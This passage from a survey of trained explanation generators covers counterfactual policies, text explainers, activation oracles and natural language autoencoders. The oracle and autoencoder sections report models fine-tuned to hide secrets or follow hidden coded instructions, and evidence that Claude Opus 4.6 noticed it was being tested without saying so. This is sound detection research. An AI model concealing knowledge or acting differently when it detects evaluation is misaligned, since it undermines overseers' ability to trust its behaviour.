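Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, retested FastAR on three datasets and found that it flipped between 87% and 98% of predictions. They had to train a separate model for each desired outcome. They also trained 100 copies to give each person a choice of counterfactuals, but these were nearly identical. Their own generator, a feedforward network that outputs probabilities for the possible values of each feature, produced much more varied suggestions. However, these were less sparse on German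 Credit, where the generator changed 39% of the features on average, compared with 4% for FastAR.

Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021), in *ReLAX*, trained a similar policy, which chooses a feature and how much to change it, and can change each feature only once. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each input to measure how much validity is lost by sharing one policy across inputs. For a model of house prices, a counterfactual had to move the prediction by at least a set threshold. The shared policy succeeded for 81% of inputs at the lowest threshold and 70% at the highest, compared with 87% and 77% for the fine-tuned copies. These differences give a rough estimate of the amortisation gap in validity, although results varied by a similar amount between runs.

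### A one-step policy for time series

Changing one value at a time works poorly for a series of 500 readings, because there are too many possible actions and each one leaves a spike. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the whole series in a single action. Like the earlier method in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021), it learns from $f$'s predictions alone and produces counterfactuals in one pass.

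Li and colleagues first train an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a series into a code of 8 to 64 numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the series from the code. A third network, the actor, takes the code $u$ and the predicted and target classes, and outputs a new code $u'$. The decoder turns $u'$ into the counterfactual $x'$. The reward is 1 if $f$ assigns $x'$ to the target class and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends.

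A reward of 0 or 1 has no slope for the actor to follow. Another network, the critic $Q$, therefore learns to predict the reward from past attempts, and because it is differentiable, the actor can train on it:

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -Q(u, y, y', u') + 0.5\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

Training takes 50,000 steps. In each step, the method adds random noise to a new candidate so that the actor explores, and $f$ then classifies the result. An inaccurate critic can mislead the actor, as an approximator can mislead the rationale generators described earlier, but with counterfactuals one query to $f$ is enough to detect the failure. The actor and critic are fully connected networks. The same scheme could use a recurrent encoder and decoder, since the actor receives only the code.

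The tests used 13 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. The series include heartbeats, traffic counts, engine sensors and hand movements, and range from 24 to 2,709 readings long. Li and colleagues compared the policy with four per-instance methods, which, unlike the policy, start again for each input. Wachter's method searches directly over the readings. TimeX (unrelated to TimeX++) keeps the result close to an average of real series, and Info-CELS blends the input with a similar series from another class. Glacier searches over an autoencoder's code, as the policy does.

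The policy's flip rate had a mean and median of 0.95 across the datasets, and most values were between 0.8 and 1.0. TimeX and Info-CELS often reached almost 1.0 but fell below 0.7 on some datasets, and Glacier fell to zero on some. The policy was therefore more consistent across datasets, though it did not always have the highest flip rate.

To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues trained three outlier detectors on the real series and applied them to the counterfactuals. The policy's outlier scores were low on all three. With an isolation forest, its average score was about 0.15 and never exceeded 0.35, while the other methods' scores ranged from 0 to 1. With a one-class support vector machine, the policy stayed below 0.1, while Wachter's method and TimeX reached about 0.4. With the local outlier factor, the policy scored about the same as every other method except Glacier, which did worse.

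The policy did worse on proximity than Wachter's method, TimeX and Info-CELS, which all made smaller total changes by both $L_1$ and $L_2$. Its largest change to any single reading was similar to that of TimeX and Info-CELS, and only Wachter's method clearly did better. The policy therefore makes moderate changes across the whole series, without sharp spikes.

Part of that distance may be unrelated to $f$. An autoencoder rarely reconstructs a series perfectly, so $x'$ would differ from $x$ even if the actor didn't change the code. A developer can estimate this reconstruction error by decoding the unchanged code and comparing the result with $x$.

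Li and colleagues also tested the effect of experience replay, which stores past attempts and reuses them to train the critic. Without it, flip rates ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 instead of 0.8 to 1.0, although the median was slightly higher. Proximity barely changed, but the counterfactuals became noticeably less realistic.

The fastest method depended on the size of the test set. On small sets, such as Coffee with 28 series and GunPoint with 150, the per-instance methods finished first because training accounted for most of the policy's total time. On medium-sized sets, the totals were similar, and the policy was often faster. On the largest sets, including FordA with 1,320 series and FreezerRegularTrain with 2,850, the policy had the lowest total time. Once trained, it generates each counterfactual in milliseconds. The policy's totals include the time to train and use it, but not the time to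 train the autoencoder.

### Reading a counterfactual that is not the smallest

A counterfactual should be close to the smallest change that works if it is to be read as a statement of what would have had to be different, which is how people often read it. In the alarm example, a generator that returns 1, 1, 1, 1 gives a valid and realistic answer with a total change of 8. A reader could conclude that the readings were 8 too high in total, when a reduction of 4 would have been enough. The answer proves only that the smallest sufficient change is at most 8. It does not show that all the changes were needed, since changing one reading would have stopped the alarm.

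A few more queries to the model can find a smaller change. Halving every change in the example gives 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2, which adds up to 8 and also stops the alarm, with a total change of 4. For a real model, a developer can try several points between the original and the counterfactual and show the user the one nearest the original that still flips the prediction. That point may look less realistic than the generator's answer, so it needs its own plausibility check.

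The smallest change leaves the sequence close to the boundary between the classes, so a small disturbance can undo it. If the first reading in 1, 2, 3, 2 rises by 0.1, the alarm goes off again. Chukwu and colleagues added random noise to counterfactuals from four per-instance methods and found that their validity was highly sensitive to it. A patient who follows such a suggestion imperfectly may not get the predicted result.

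For an engineer, however, the smallest change may be the most useful. If a tiny, meaningless alteration to a heartbeat flips the diagnosis, the model has a weakness. A generator that produces only realistic heartbeats will not reveal it, so the engineer should also run a search without a realism term.

Users may prefer realistic counterfactuals. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) built a generator based on a variational autoencoder that emphasises realism, and tested it on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters. It received the highest interpretability scores in their human study, and they conclude that sparsity alone is not enough. These scores do not measure whether people correctly understand how $f$ behaves.

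Even a small, realistic change may be impossible to make. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of a person with diabetes, who cannot directly lower a single glucose reading but can eat fewer carbohydrates, which affects the readings that follow. FastAR's transition rule can represent such effects in a table, but the heartbeat generator, SPARCE and the one-step policy learn only which series look real, not which actions would produce them.

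## Generating explanations in words

One query to $f$ shows whether a counterfactual works, but an explanation in words is harder to check. For example, "the review is negative because 'not' reverses 'good'" is true of the original sentiment model but false of the updated version, in which "good" alone scores no higher than an empty text and the low score comes entirely from "not". Both versions return 0.1 for the review, and a reader would find the sentence equally convincing for either.

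A network can learn to write explanations from examples unrelated to the black-box model $f$, so how much its text reveals about $f$ depends largely on where the training sentences come from.

### Recurrent generators trained on human sentences

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a recurrent network to complete sentences such as "This is a cardinal because ...". They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five human-written descriptions per photograph. The generator consists of two stacked LSTMs. The first takes the previous word as input, and the second combines the first's output with the predicted species and image features to produce a probability for each possible next word. The image features come from the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier, so the method does not treat the classifier as a strict black box.

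Imitating the descriptions is not enough, because many of them ("a white bird with grey wings") fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\,p(C \mid \tilde w)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $C$ the species, $w$ a human sentence and $\tilde w$ a sentence sampled from the generator. The first term rewards the generator for imitating the human sentence. In the second, a separate LSTM predicts the species from the sampled sentence alone, and the generator gets a higher reward when the prediction is right. The generator learns from this term through the policy gradient, as Lei and colleagues' rationale selector does.

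The generator scored 29.2 on METEOR, which measures how closely the words of a generated sentence match those of human-written ones, counting synonyms as matches. A captioning model given only the image scored 27.7. A "definition" model given only the species, which therefore wrote the same sentence for every cardinal, scored 27.9. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences of five models for 91 images. The full generator had the best average rank, 2.78, but the definition model, which did not use the images, was close behind at 2.92.

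Hendricks and colleagues call their generated sentences justifications, which point out evidence in the image that fits the label. They contrast these with introspective explanations, which describe how the classifier reached the label. The people who described the birds knew nothing about the classifier, so if the classifier recognised western grebes by the water around them, the generator would still write about the red eye. The generator also justifies mistakes. When the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the generator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak.

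Ehsan and colleagues took a similar approach to explaining actions. They trained a GRU encoder-decoder on the reasons that players of the video game *Frogger* gave aloud for their moves. In this model, one recurrent network processes the input and another generates the sentence. The network learns why people make a move, but a game-playing program may make the same move for a different reason.

*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) tries to tie explanations more closely to the classifier by feeding the classifier's internal activations to the text generator. The classifier passes image features through up to three hidden layers to produce a list of species probabilities. Barratt trained the classifier first, then kept it fixed while training a two-layer LSTM to generate a human-style description from the classifier's activations, joined into one long vector.

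| What the LSTM receives | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 |
| Species probabilities only | 35.0 |
| Activations, one hidden layer | 36.1 |
| Activations, two hidden layers | 37.9 |
| Activations, three hidden layers | 31.7 |
| Hendricks and colleagues' generator | 29.2 |

Barratt presents a METEOR score of 37.9 as an advance on Hendricks and colleagues' 29.2, and treats the lead over the version with only image features as evidence that the activations contain the classifier's reasoning. However, METEOR compares the output with people's descriptions of the bird, without considering the classifier's reasoning. The LSTM that received only image features had no information about the classifier's hidden layers or prediction, yet scored 32.2, well above 29.2. The LSTM that received only species probabilities scored 35.0, probably by memorising the best sentence for each species.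 Adding the hidden layers raised that score by 2.9 points, but they may only have carried details of the individual bird, which help to match a human description whether or not the classifier uses them.

For one photograph of a tree sparrow, the version with species probabilities cited a brown belly, and the version with two hidden layers cited a white one. METEOR measures which sentence is closer to the human ones, but to find out whether the belly's colour affects the classifier's output, someone would have to recolour it and run the classifier again.

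### Training on text that comes from the model

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, trained T5-Large, a transformer, on about 200,000 artificial classification tasks instead of human descriptions. A program generated each task from a known rule, such as "if fruit color is red, then apple", and the model learned to recover the rule from 10 to 12 labelled examples. To explain a real classifier, MaNtLE takes about ten inputs with the classifier's predictions, written as text, and returns a rule. It works with a strict black box and needs no retraining for a new $f$. However, its rules describe a group of predictions, so they are less specific than the other explanations in this section.

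A computer can apply these rules, which makes them easy to test. Menon and colleagues measured how often a rule agrees with $f$ on the ten examples that MaNtLE saw, which they call faithfulness, and on new examples, which they call simulatability. They compared MaNtLE with LIME and with Anchors, a method that searches for if-then rules, and allowed at most 15 queries to $f$. These are the results when $f$ is a neural network:

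| Data | Measure | LIME | Anchors | MaNtLE, one rule | MaNtLE, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Same examples | 53.9% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 75.1% |
| Income | New examples | 50.8% | 50.7% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Travel insurance | Same examples | 52.6% | 61.3% | 57.5% | 72.1% |
| Travel insurance | New examples | 51.3% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Reoffending | Same examples | 51.7% | 77.4% | 52.4% | 69.7% |
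| Reoffending | New examples | 50.0% | 58.5% | 51.4% | 51.3% |

In the last column, MaNtLE writes one rule per feature and keeps the rule that fits the ten examples best. Faithfulness, the rate of agreement with $f$ (50% for a coin toss), is then measured on the same ten examples, so the score rises even if the chosen rule fits them by luck. On the income data, choosing among several rules added 19 points on the original examples and 7 on new ones. On the reoffending data, it added 17 points on the original examples and none on new ones. The scores on new examples are the better guide, and Anchors was clearly ahead on these for two of the three datasets.

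MaNtLE did better in a study with 23 crowd workers on the income data, where its rules improved their predictions of $f$'s behaviour in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. LIME's explanations improved predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%, and Anchors' explanations improved them in 19% and worsened them in 31%, even without the limit of 15 queries. However, clear wording can hide an error. When the true rule of an artificial task had two conditions, MaNtLE gave only one and added "definitely".

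*GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds its training text from measurements of $f$. Here $f$ classifies items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations, using the text of each item and its neighbours. A saliency method first scores every word by its influence on the prediction. A program then writes out the important part of the network as a document, with each word followed by its score, and a language model turns the document into several possible explanations.

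The next stage, expert iteration, improves that language model. It repeatedly scores the explanations, keeps the best ones, fine-tunes the model on them and generates new ones. An explanation $E$ gets three scores:

$$s_{\text{input}} = \log\frac{P(R \mid G_M, E)}{P(R \mid G_M)}, \qquad s_{\text{output}} = \log\frac{P(\hat y \mid E)}{P(\hat y)}, \qquad s_{\text{length}} = \frac{|E|}{|G|}$$

$R$ stands for the words that the saliency method marked as important, $G$ for the full text, $G_M$ for the text with those words blanked out, and $\hat y$ for $f$'s prediction. If the explanation raises the probability of guessing the missing words from 0.1 to 0.4, the input score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Explanations in the better half on all three scores become training data for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which learns to write them from the text and the prediction alone. It therefore doesn't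 need the saliency scores, which often require gradients of $f$.

GraphNarrator's explanations were enough to recover $f$'s prediction in 95% to 97% of cases, compared with 82% to 95% for explanations that GPT-4o wrote without training for the task. But when Pan and colleagues left out the saliency scores, the figure on one of the citation datasets stayed at 97%. Recovering the prediction therefore doesn't show that the text reflects what influenced $f$. One of the published examples opens by naming the predicted category, which leaks the label unless the tester deletes that sentence.

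The input score is more informative, and it fell from 0.418 to 0.402 without saliency. The drop is small, and GraphNarrator's training selected explanations by this same score, a weakness DeepFaith shares. The method can also be slow on very large inputs, a few of which took more than two minutes to explain.

### Generators that read activations

The most capable generators of text explanations today use the activations of $f$ as input, so they need more than black-box access. In these studies, $f$ is a large language model. Its activations are long vectors, one for each input token, that each layer updates and passes to the next. The generator receives one or more of these vectors. The generators are transformers, and most are fine-tuned copies of $f$.

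Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained such generators on the results of three slower procedures. Each procedure answers a different question about $f$:

- **What does a direction in the activations represent?** The procedure looks for the description that best predicts on which words the direction is active. The answer might be "city names".
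- **What happens if someone replaces part of the activations?** $f$ completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of". The generator has to predict whether the completion changes, and to what.
- **What happens if someone deletes part of the input?** $f$ answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The generator has to predict the answer without the hint.

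For the first question, $f$ was Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model graded each description by its similarity to a reference description. For the other two, $f$ was Qwen3-8B, and an answer counted only if it was completely right.

| Question | Trained copy of $f$ | Trained different model | Copy of $f$ without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a direction (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
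| Replaced activations (% right) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Deleted hint (% right) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Asking a language model about itself works badly without training. The untrained copy of $f$ predicted that deleting the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but deleting it changed the answer in about half. After training, the copy did better than a different model on all three questions.

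The generator for deleted hints receives only text, so the different model's 58.1% also roughly indicates what someone with only black-box access could achieve. The copy probably did better because it tends to answer the questions as $f$ does. But a generator is hardly needed here, because running $f$ once without the hint shows exactly how it answers, and takes less computation than a model of the same size needs to write a sentence.

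Amortisation is more useful for describing directions, because the slow procedure has to examine many inputs for each one. The generator's descriptions predicted a direction's activity slightly better than the reference descriptions did (correlations of 0.451 and 0.433), although it had learned from descriptions of the same kind. This fits the earlier finding that a generator can average out noise in its labels. The generator also reached 71% of its final score on the similarity test with only 0.8% of the training data.

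A recurrent $f$ that classifies heartbeats or sensor readings could not use this approach directly, because a copy of $f$ cannot write sentences. The developer would have to connect its hidden states to a separate language model through a learned projection. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers accuracy. On whole activation vectors, rather than single directions, a copy of Llama scored 49.7, and Qwen with a projection scored 21.1. For a larger Llama model, training the projection beforehand to align the two sets of activations raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8.

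### Asking an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a generator to answer any question about a set of activations. The question comes with placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. At each placeholder, the oracle adds the activation $v$ to its own vector $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

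The training data consist of about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions that $f$ received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle must predict the words just before or after the activations, and ordinary text provides unlimited examples of this task. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one graphics processor.

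The tests used versions of $f$ that had learned a secret through fine-tuning. In the *Taboo* game, for instance, $f$ gives hints about a word that never appears in the text, so an oracle cannot succeed by reconstructing the text from the activations. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the internals of $f$. When $f$ followed instructions hidden in a coded string, the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.

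Black-box methods were competitive with the oracle. The best of them made $f$ continue a message that began "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on two of three secret-keeping tasks. In another test, $f$ had learned facts about invented people. Oracles given activations on a person's name recovered about 14% of the facts for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that $f$ does not know it.

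The oracles had seen activations only from the original models, before fine-tuning. Training an oracle on the fine-tuned model that it will examine might seem like an obvious improvement. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tried this with five secret words and found that it made the oracle worse. They compared three kinds of oracle on models that had trained only on *Taboo* and gave cooperative hints:

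| Activations that the oracle trained on | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model struggled to report "leaf" but could still report "moon", even with a model that held both secrets. It had probably learned to ignore traces of "leaf" because they were present throughout its training data but almost never helped to answer the questions. When the secret-keeping models had learned to refuse direct questions, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

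A simple linear classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's internal activations, so the information was present but was lost on the way to the output. This loss occurred mostly in the middle layers. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made "leaf" more likely again but did not fully restore the oracle. The simplest remedy is to use an oracle trained on the original model, or to query several oracles with different training. The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model and artificial secrets, so it does not show how common such blind spots are elsewhere.

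### Confidence in an answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often answers even when it has little to go on. A user would want to know which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to attach a confidence to each answer, using four oracles and 20 secret words. Two of the oracles gave these results:

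| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that the oracle writes | 41% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 22% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 41% | 0.26 | 0.84 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
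| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40% | 0.06 | 0.83 | 22% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Choice from the 20 possible words | 65% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 59% | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Separation is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

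Asking the Gemma oracle for a confidence score does not work. It output "100" almost every time but was right in 21.7% of cases, which gives a calibration error of 0.783. Measuring the probability it assigns to each of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", does give a useful signal. The most likely label is nearly always "very high", but its probability tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

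If the user can list the possible answers, the oracle should score each of them instead of answering in free text. This nearly tripled the Gemma oracle's accuracy, so the oracle had more information than its free-text answers showed. Its wrong free-text answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question, and a fixed list excludes such words.

Someone looking for an unknown problem has no such list, so the best option is to sample the answer several times and check how often the same one comes back. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. Repeated sampling takes more computation per explanation, which reduces the advantage of having a trained generator. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also needs adjusting for each oracle, and five secret words with known answers were enough to set it. Accuracy also depends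 heavily on the choice of layer. One oracle's accuracy rose from 6% with activations from halfway through a 27-billion-parameter model to 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle can train only on questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the activation itself as the target. One copy of $f$, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

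$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\,\big]$$

Hendricks and colleagues used a similar test when they had a second network predict the species from the sentence, but here the text has to convey the whole activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer samples its words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

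This loss does not require the explanations to make sense to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries in which another language model describes what a model reading a passage might be tracking. After this stage, the explanations account for 30% to 40% of the variation between activations, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to between 60% and 80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the explanations readable. In some early runs without supervised training, the reconstructions improved while the explanations became garbled.

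Readable text could still contain a private code between the two networks. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations nevertheless contain many false statements. Some describe things that are not in the input, which is easy to check against the input itself. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation mentioned a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Such errors were fairly common, and more training did not reduce them. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and even false statements were usually related to the topic.

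Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two ways to spot false statements. A statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, or if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse, although the second signal is too noisy to judge individual statements. They recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and treating single details with suspicion.

Statements about what $f$ is "thinking" are harder to verify, because nobody can look up the right answer. One test is to change the activation and see what $f$ does. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and related words in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to $f$'s activations. With a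 strong enough change, $f$ stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result supports the claim about "rabbit" but is not evidence for the other statements in the explanation.

Another test is to change the situation in a way that should change the explanation. Language models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and their output does not always mention it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations for Opus 4.6 referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's own output never mentioned it. In real coding sessions, the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test questions to look more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where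 the researchers tried it. The rates are useful for comparing settings, but they do not measure how confident $f$ is that it is being tested.

The explanations have also helped people find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

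The main obstacle to continuous use is the amount of computation it requires. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything longer and apply the method to selected passages instead.

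## Explaining a stream of inputs and a model that changes

Recurrence helps a generator keep up with a stream of data, but it doesn't keep the generator's explanations current when the owners of $f$ retrain $f$. To keep them current, a developer can retrain the generator too, use a generator that takes $f$'s weights as input, or maintain running estimates without a generator.

### Explaining each element as it arrives

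A forward-only RNN can score each element of a stream as it arrives, with the same amount of work at every step. Its representation of each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, which is how *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* (2023) defines an incremental encoder. A bidirectional network needs the complete sequence before it can score any element, and a stream may never end.

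One workaround is to treat the words so far as a complete text and rerun the backward pass after each new word. For a 145-word review, this takes 145 forward steps and 10,585 backward steps, compared with 145 of each for a network that waits until the end. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) tested five networks this way on ten English datasets for labelling words or classifying sentences. The bidirectional networks kept most of their quality on partial input, although BERT, the most accurate on complete sentences, lost more quality than the others. They also revised earlier labels as new words came in, which a forward-only LSTM never does when it labels words. Waiting for one or two more words before fixing a label helped, as did training on sentences cut off at random points. The networks predicted labels such as parts of speech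 rather than importance scores, but a generator that scores words as they arrive also lacks later context.

In the earlier example of "not good" and "not bad", the best immediate score for "not" was −0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.16 in both reviews. A generator that waits for one more word can give the right scores, −0.5 and +0.3, which reduces the error to zero. A one-word delay is too short for "not very good", and no fixed delay suits every text. A developer can train several generators, each with a different delay, and pick the shortest delay beyond which the error on held-out texts stops falling.

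Waiting is unnecessary if $f$ produces an output at every step and users want an explanation of the current output. After "not", $f$ returns 0.3, and a score of −0.2 correctly explains the fall from 0.5. After "good", $f$ returns 0.1, and the scores become −0.5 and +0.1. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) explains each prediction for intensive care patients this way, using all the time steps so far. However, a new element can change the scores of all the earlier ones, so the number of scores to compute at each step grows with the stream. To keep the work per step constant, a generator can rescore only the last few elements and give everything older a single joint score.

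Some streams also arrive in short units, such as heartbeats. A bidirectional generator that explains one heartbeat at a time has to wait only about a second for the beat to end.

### TimeSHAP: perturbing the sequence afresh

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent black-box models. Its $f$ uses a GRU to process a bank client's logins, account changes and payments, and scores each payment for the risk of account takeover. Ordinary KernelSHAP would alter only the newest event and leave the GRU's hidden state unchanged, so it would attribute the whole score to that event. TimeSHAP replaces events anywhere in the sequence with average values, runs $f$ on each altered sequence and fits KernelSHAP's regression to the outputs. It doesn't need access to $f$'s internals.

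The newest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the newest payment contributed 0.001. A change to the account four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the payment just before the newest one contributed 0.24.

A sequence of $l$ events has $2^l$ subsets. Bento and colleagues use at most 32,000 of them, enough for exact Shapley values only when a sequence has fewer than about 15 events. Just 10% of their sequences were that short, and the median length was 138.5. They therefore group old events that contribute little. The algorithm splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part, and computes the Shapley value of the old part as if it were one feature:

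$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{all}) - f(\text{recent})\big]$$

At first the recent part contains only the newest event. The split then moves back one event at a time until $|w_{\text{old}}|$ falls below a threshold, after which the old part counts as a single feature. In the sequence of 286 events, this left nine recent events and one group of 277, so the number of subsets fell from $2^{286}$ to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The number of model runs needed to find the split grows only linearly with sequence length.

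With a threshold of 0.025, the median length fell to 14, and exact values became possible for 58.3% of sequences. The standard deviation of the scores between runs fell from 1.71 times their average without pruning to 0.98 times, which is still high. The threshold applies to the old events' combined contribution, so pruning can hide important events that cancel out, such as two with scores of +0.3 and −0.3.

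TimeSHAP has to recompute its explanation each time a new event arrives. Even 14 features have 16,384 subsets, and $f$ has to process a whole sequence for each, while a forward-only generator takes a single step. Such a generator could learn from TimeSHAP's scores and output one score for each of the last 13 events and one for everything before them. This would match the detail of TimeSHAP's pruned explanations for about half of the fraud sequences. Others need a longer window, since the longest sequence still had 1,130 events after pruning. Bento and colleagues did not train a generator, so the loss of fidelity is unknown.

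### Why a generator goes out of date

A generator's parameters store what it learned about one version of $f$, so they can become outdated when $f$ changes. Saved explanations have the same problem. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes collecting observations about a model over time and ties each collection to a single version. After an update, the inputs in the collection are still useful, but the predictions and explanations are not.

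*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) derives a way to detect outdated attributions without computing new ones. When scores satisfy completeness, they sum to $f$'s output minus a baseline. If this difference changes after an update, at least one score must have changed too. The paper's system, CDLEEDS, monitors groups of similar recent inputs in this way and flags the explanations that need recalculating.

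The test can miss a change, however. The update to the sentiment model described earlier leaves the total the same and changes both scores:

| | Empty text | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Score for "not" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| After the update | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Both pairs of scores add up to −0.4, so the test detects no error and the generator receives no signal of the change. Only queries on parts of the review, such as "good" alone, detect the change.

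A generator can also become less accurate while $f$ stays the same. Haug and colleagues distinguish drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes from drift in the inputs alone. The second kind is enough to make a generator less accurate, because training minimised its average loss on the old mix of inputs. For example, if a shop starts selling a new type of product, the generator may explain reviews of that product badly.

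### Retraining the generator with the model

In *Lifelong Explainer for Lifelong Learners*, Situ, Maruf and colleagues (2021) extend L2E, their method for training a generator on a teacher's scores, to a model that keeps learning. They call the extension Lifelong Explanation. Their $f$ was a small version of BERT that learned to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews in ten product categories, one category after another. The generator was again a transformer encoder.

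After $f$ has learned a new category, the teacher explains the new training reviews, and the generator trains on these explanations. Training only on new reviews could make the generator forget how to explain old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Situ and colleagues use experience replay, which mixes stored reviews from earlier categories into the training. They stored 64 reviews per category, and each training step combined eight new reviews with eight old ones.

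The right label for an old review may have changed along with $f$, so the teacher explains the stored reviews again using the current model. To test whether this matters, the researchers used the same masking test as for L2E, in which a larger fall in $f$'s log-odds means higher fidelity. These are the average falls over all ten categories at the end of training:

| Training of the generator | Teacher: LRP | Teacher: LIME |
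|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.65 | 5.71 |
| Replay with the old labels | 3.63 | 5.66 |
| Replay with fresh labels | 3.98 | 5.77 |

Replaying old labels was no better than no replay. Fresh labels clearly improved the results with LRP. With LIME, the final difference was small, though it was larger at some earlier stages, such as after the eighth category (5.64 with fresh labels, 5.29 with old ones and 5.01 without replay). The test may understate the danger of forgetting, because all ten tasks involved judging the sentiment of reviews, and a generator trained only on book reviews would already have learned many of the words that matter in music reviews.

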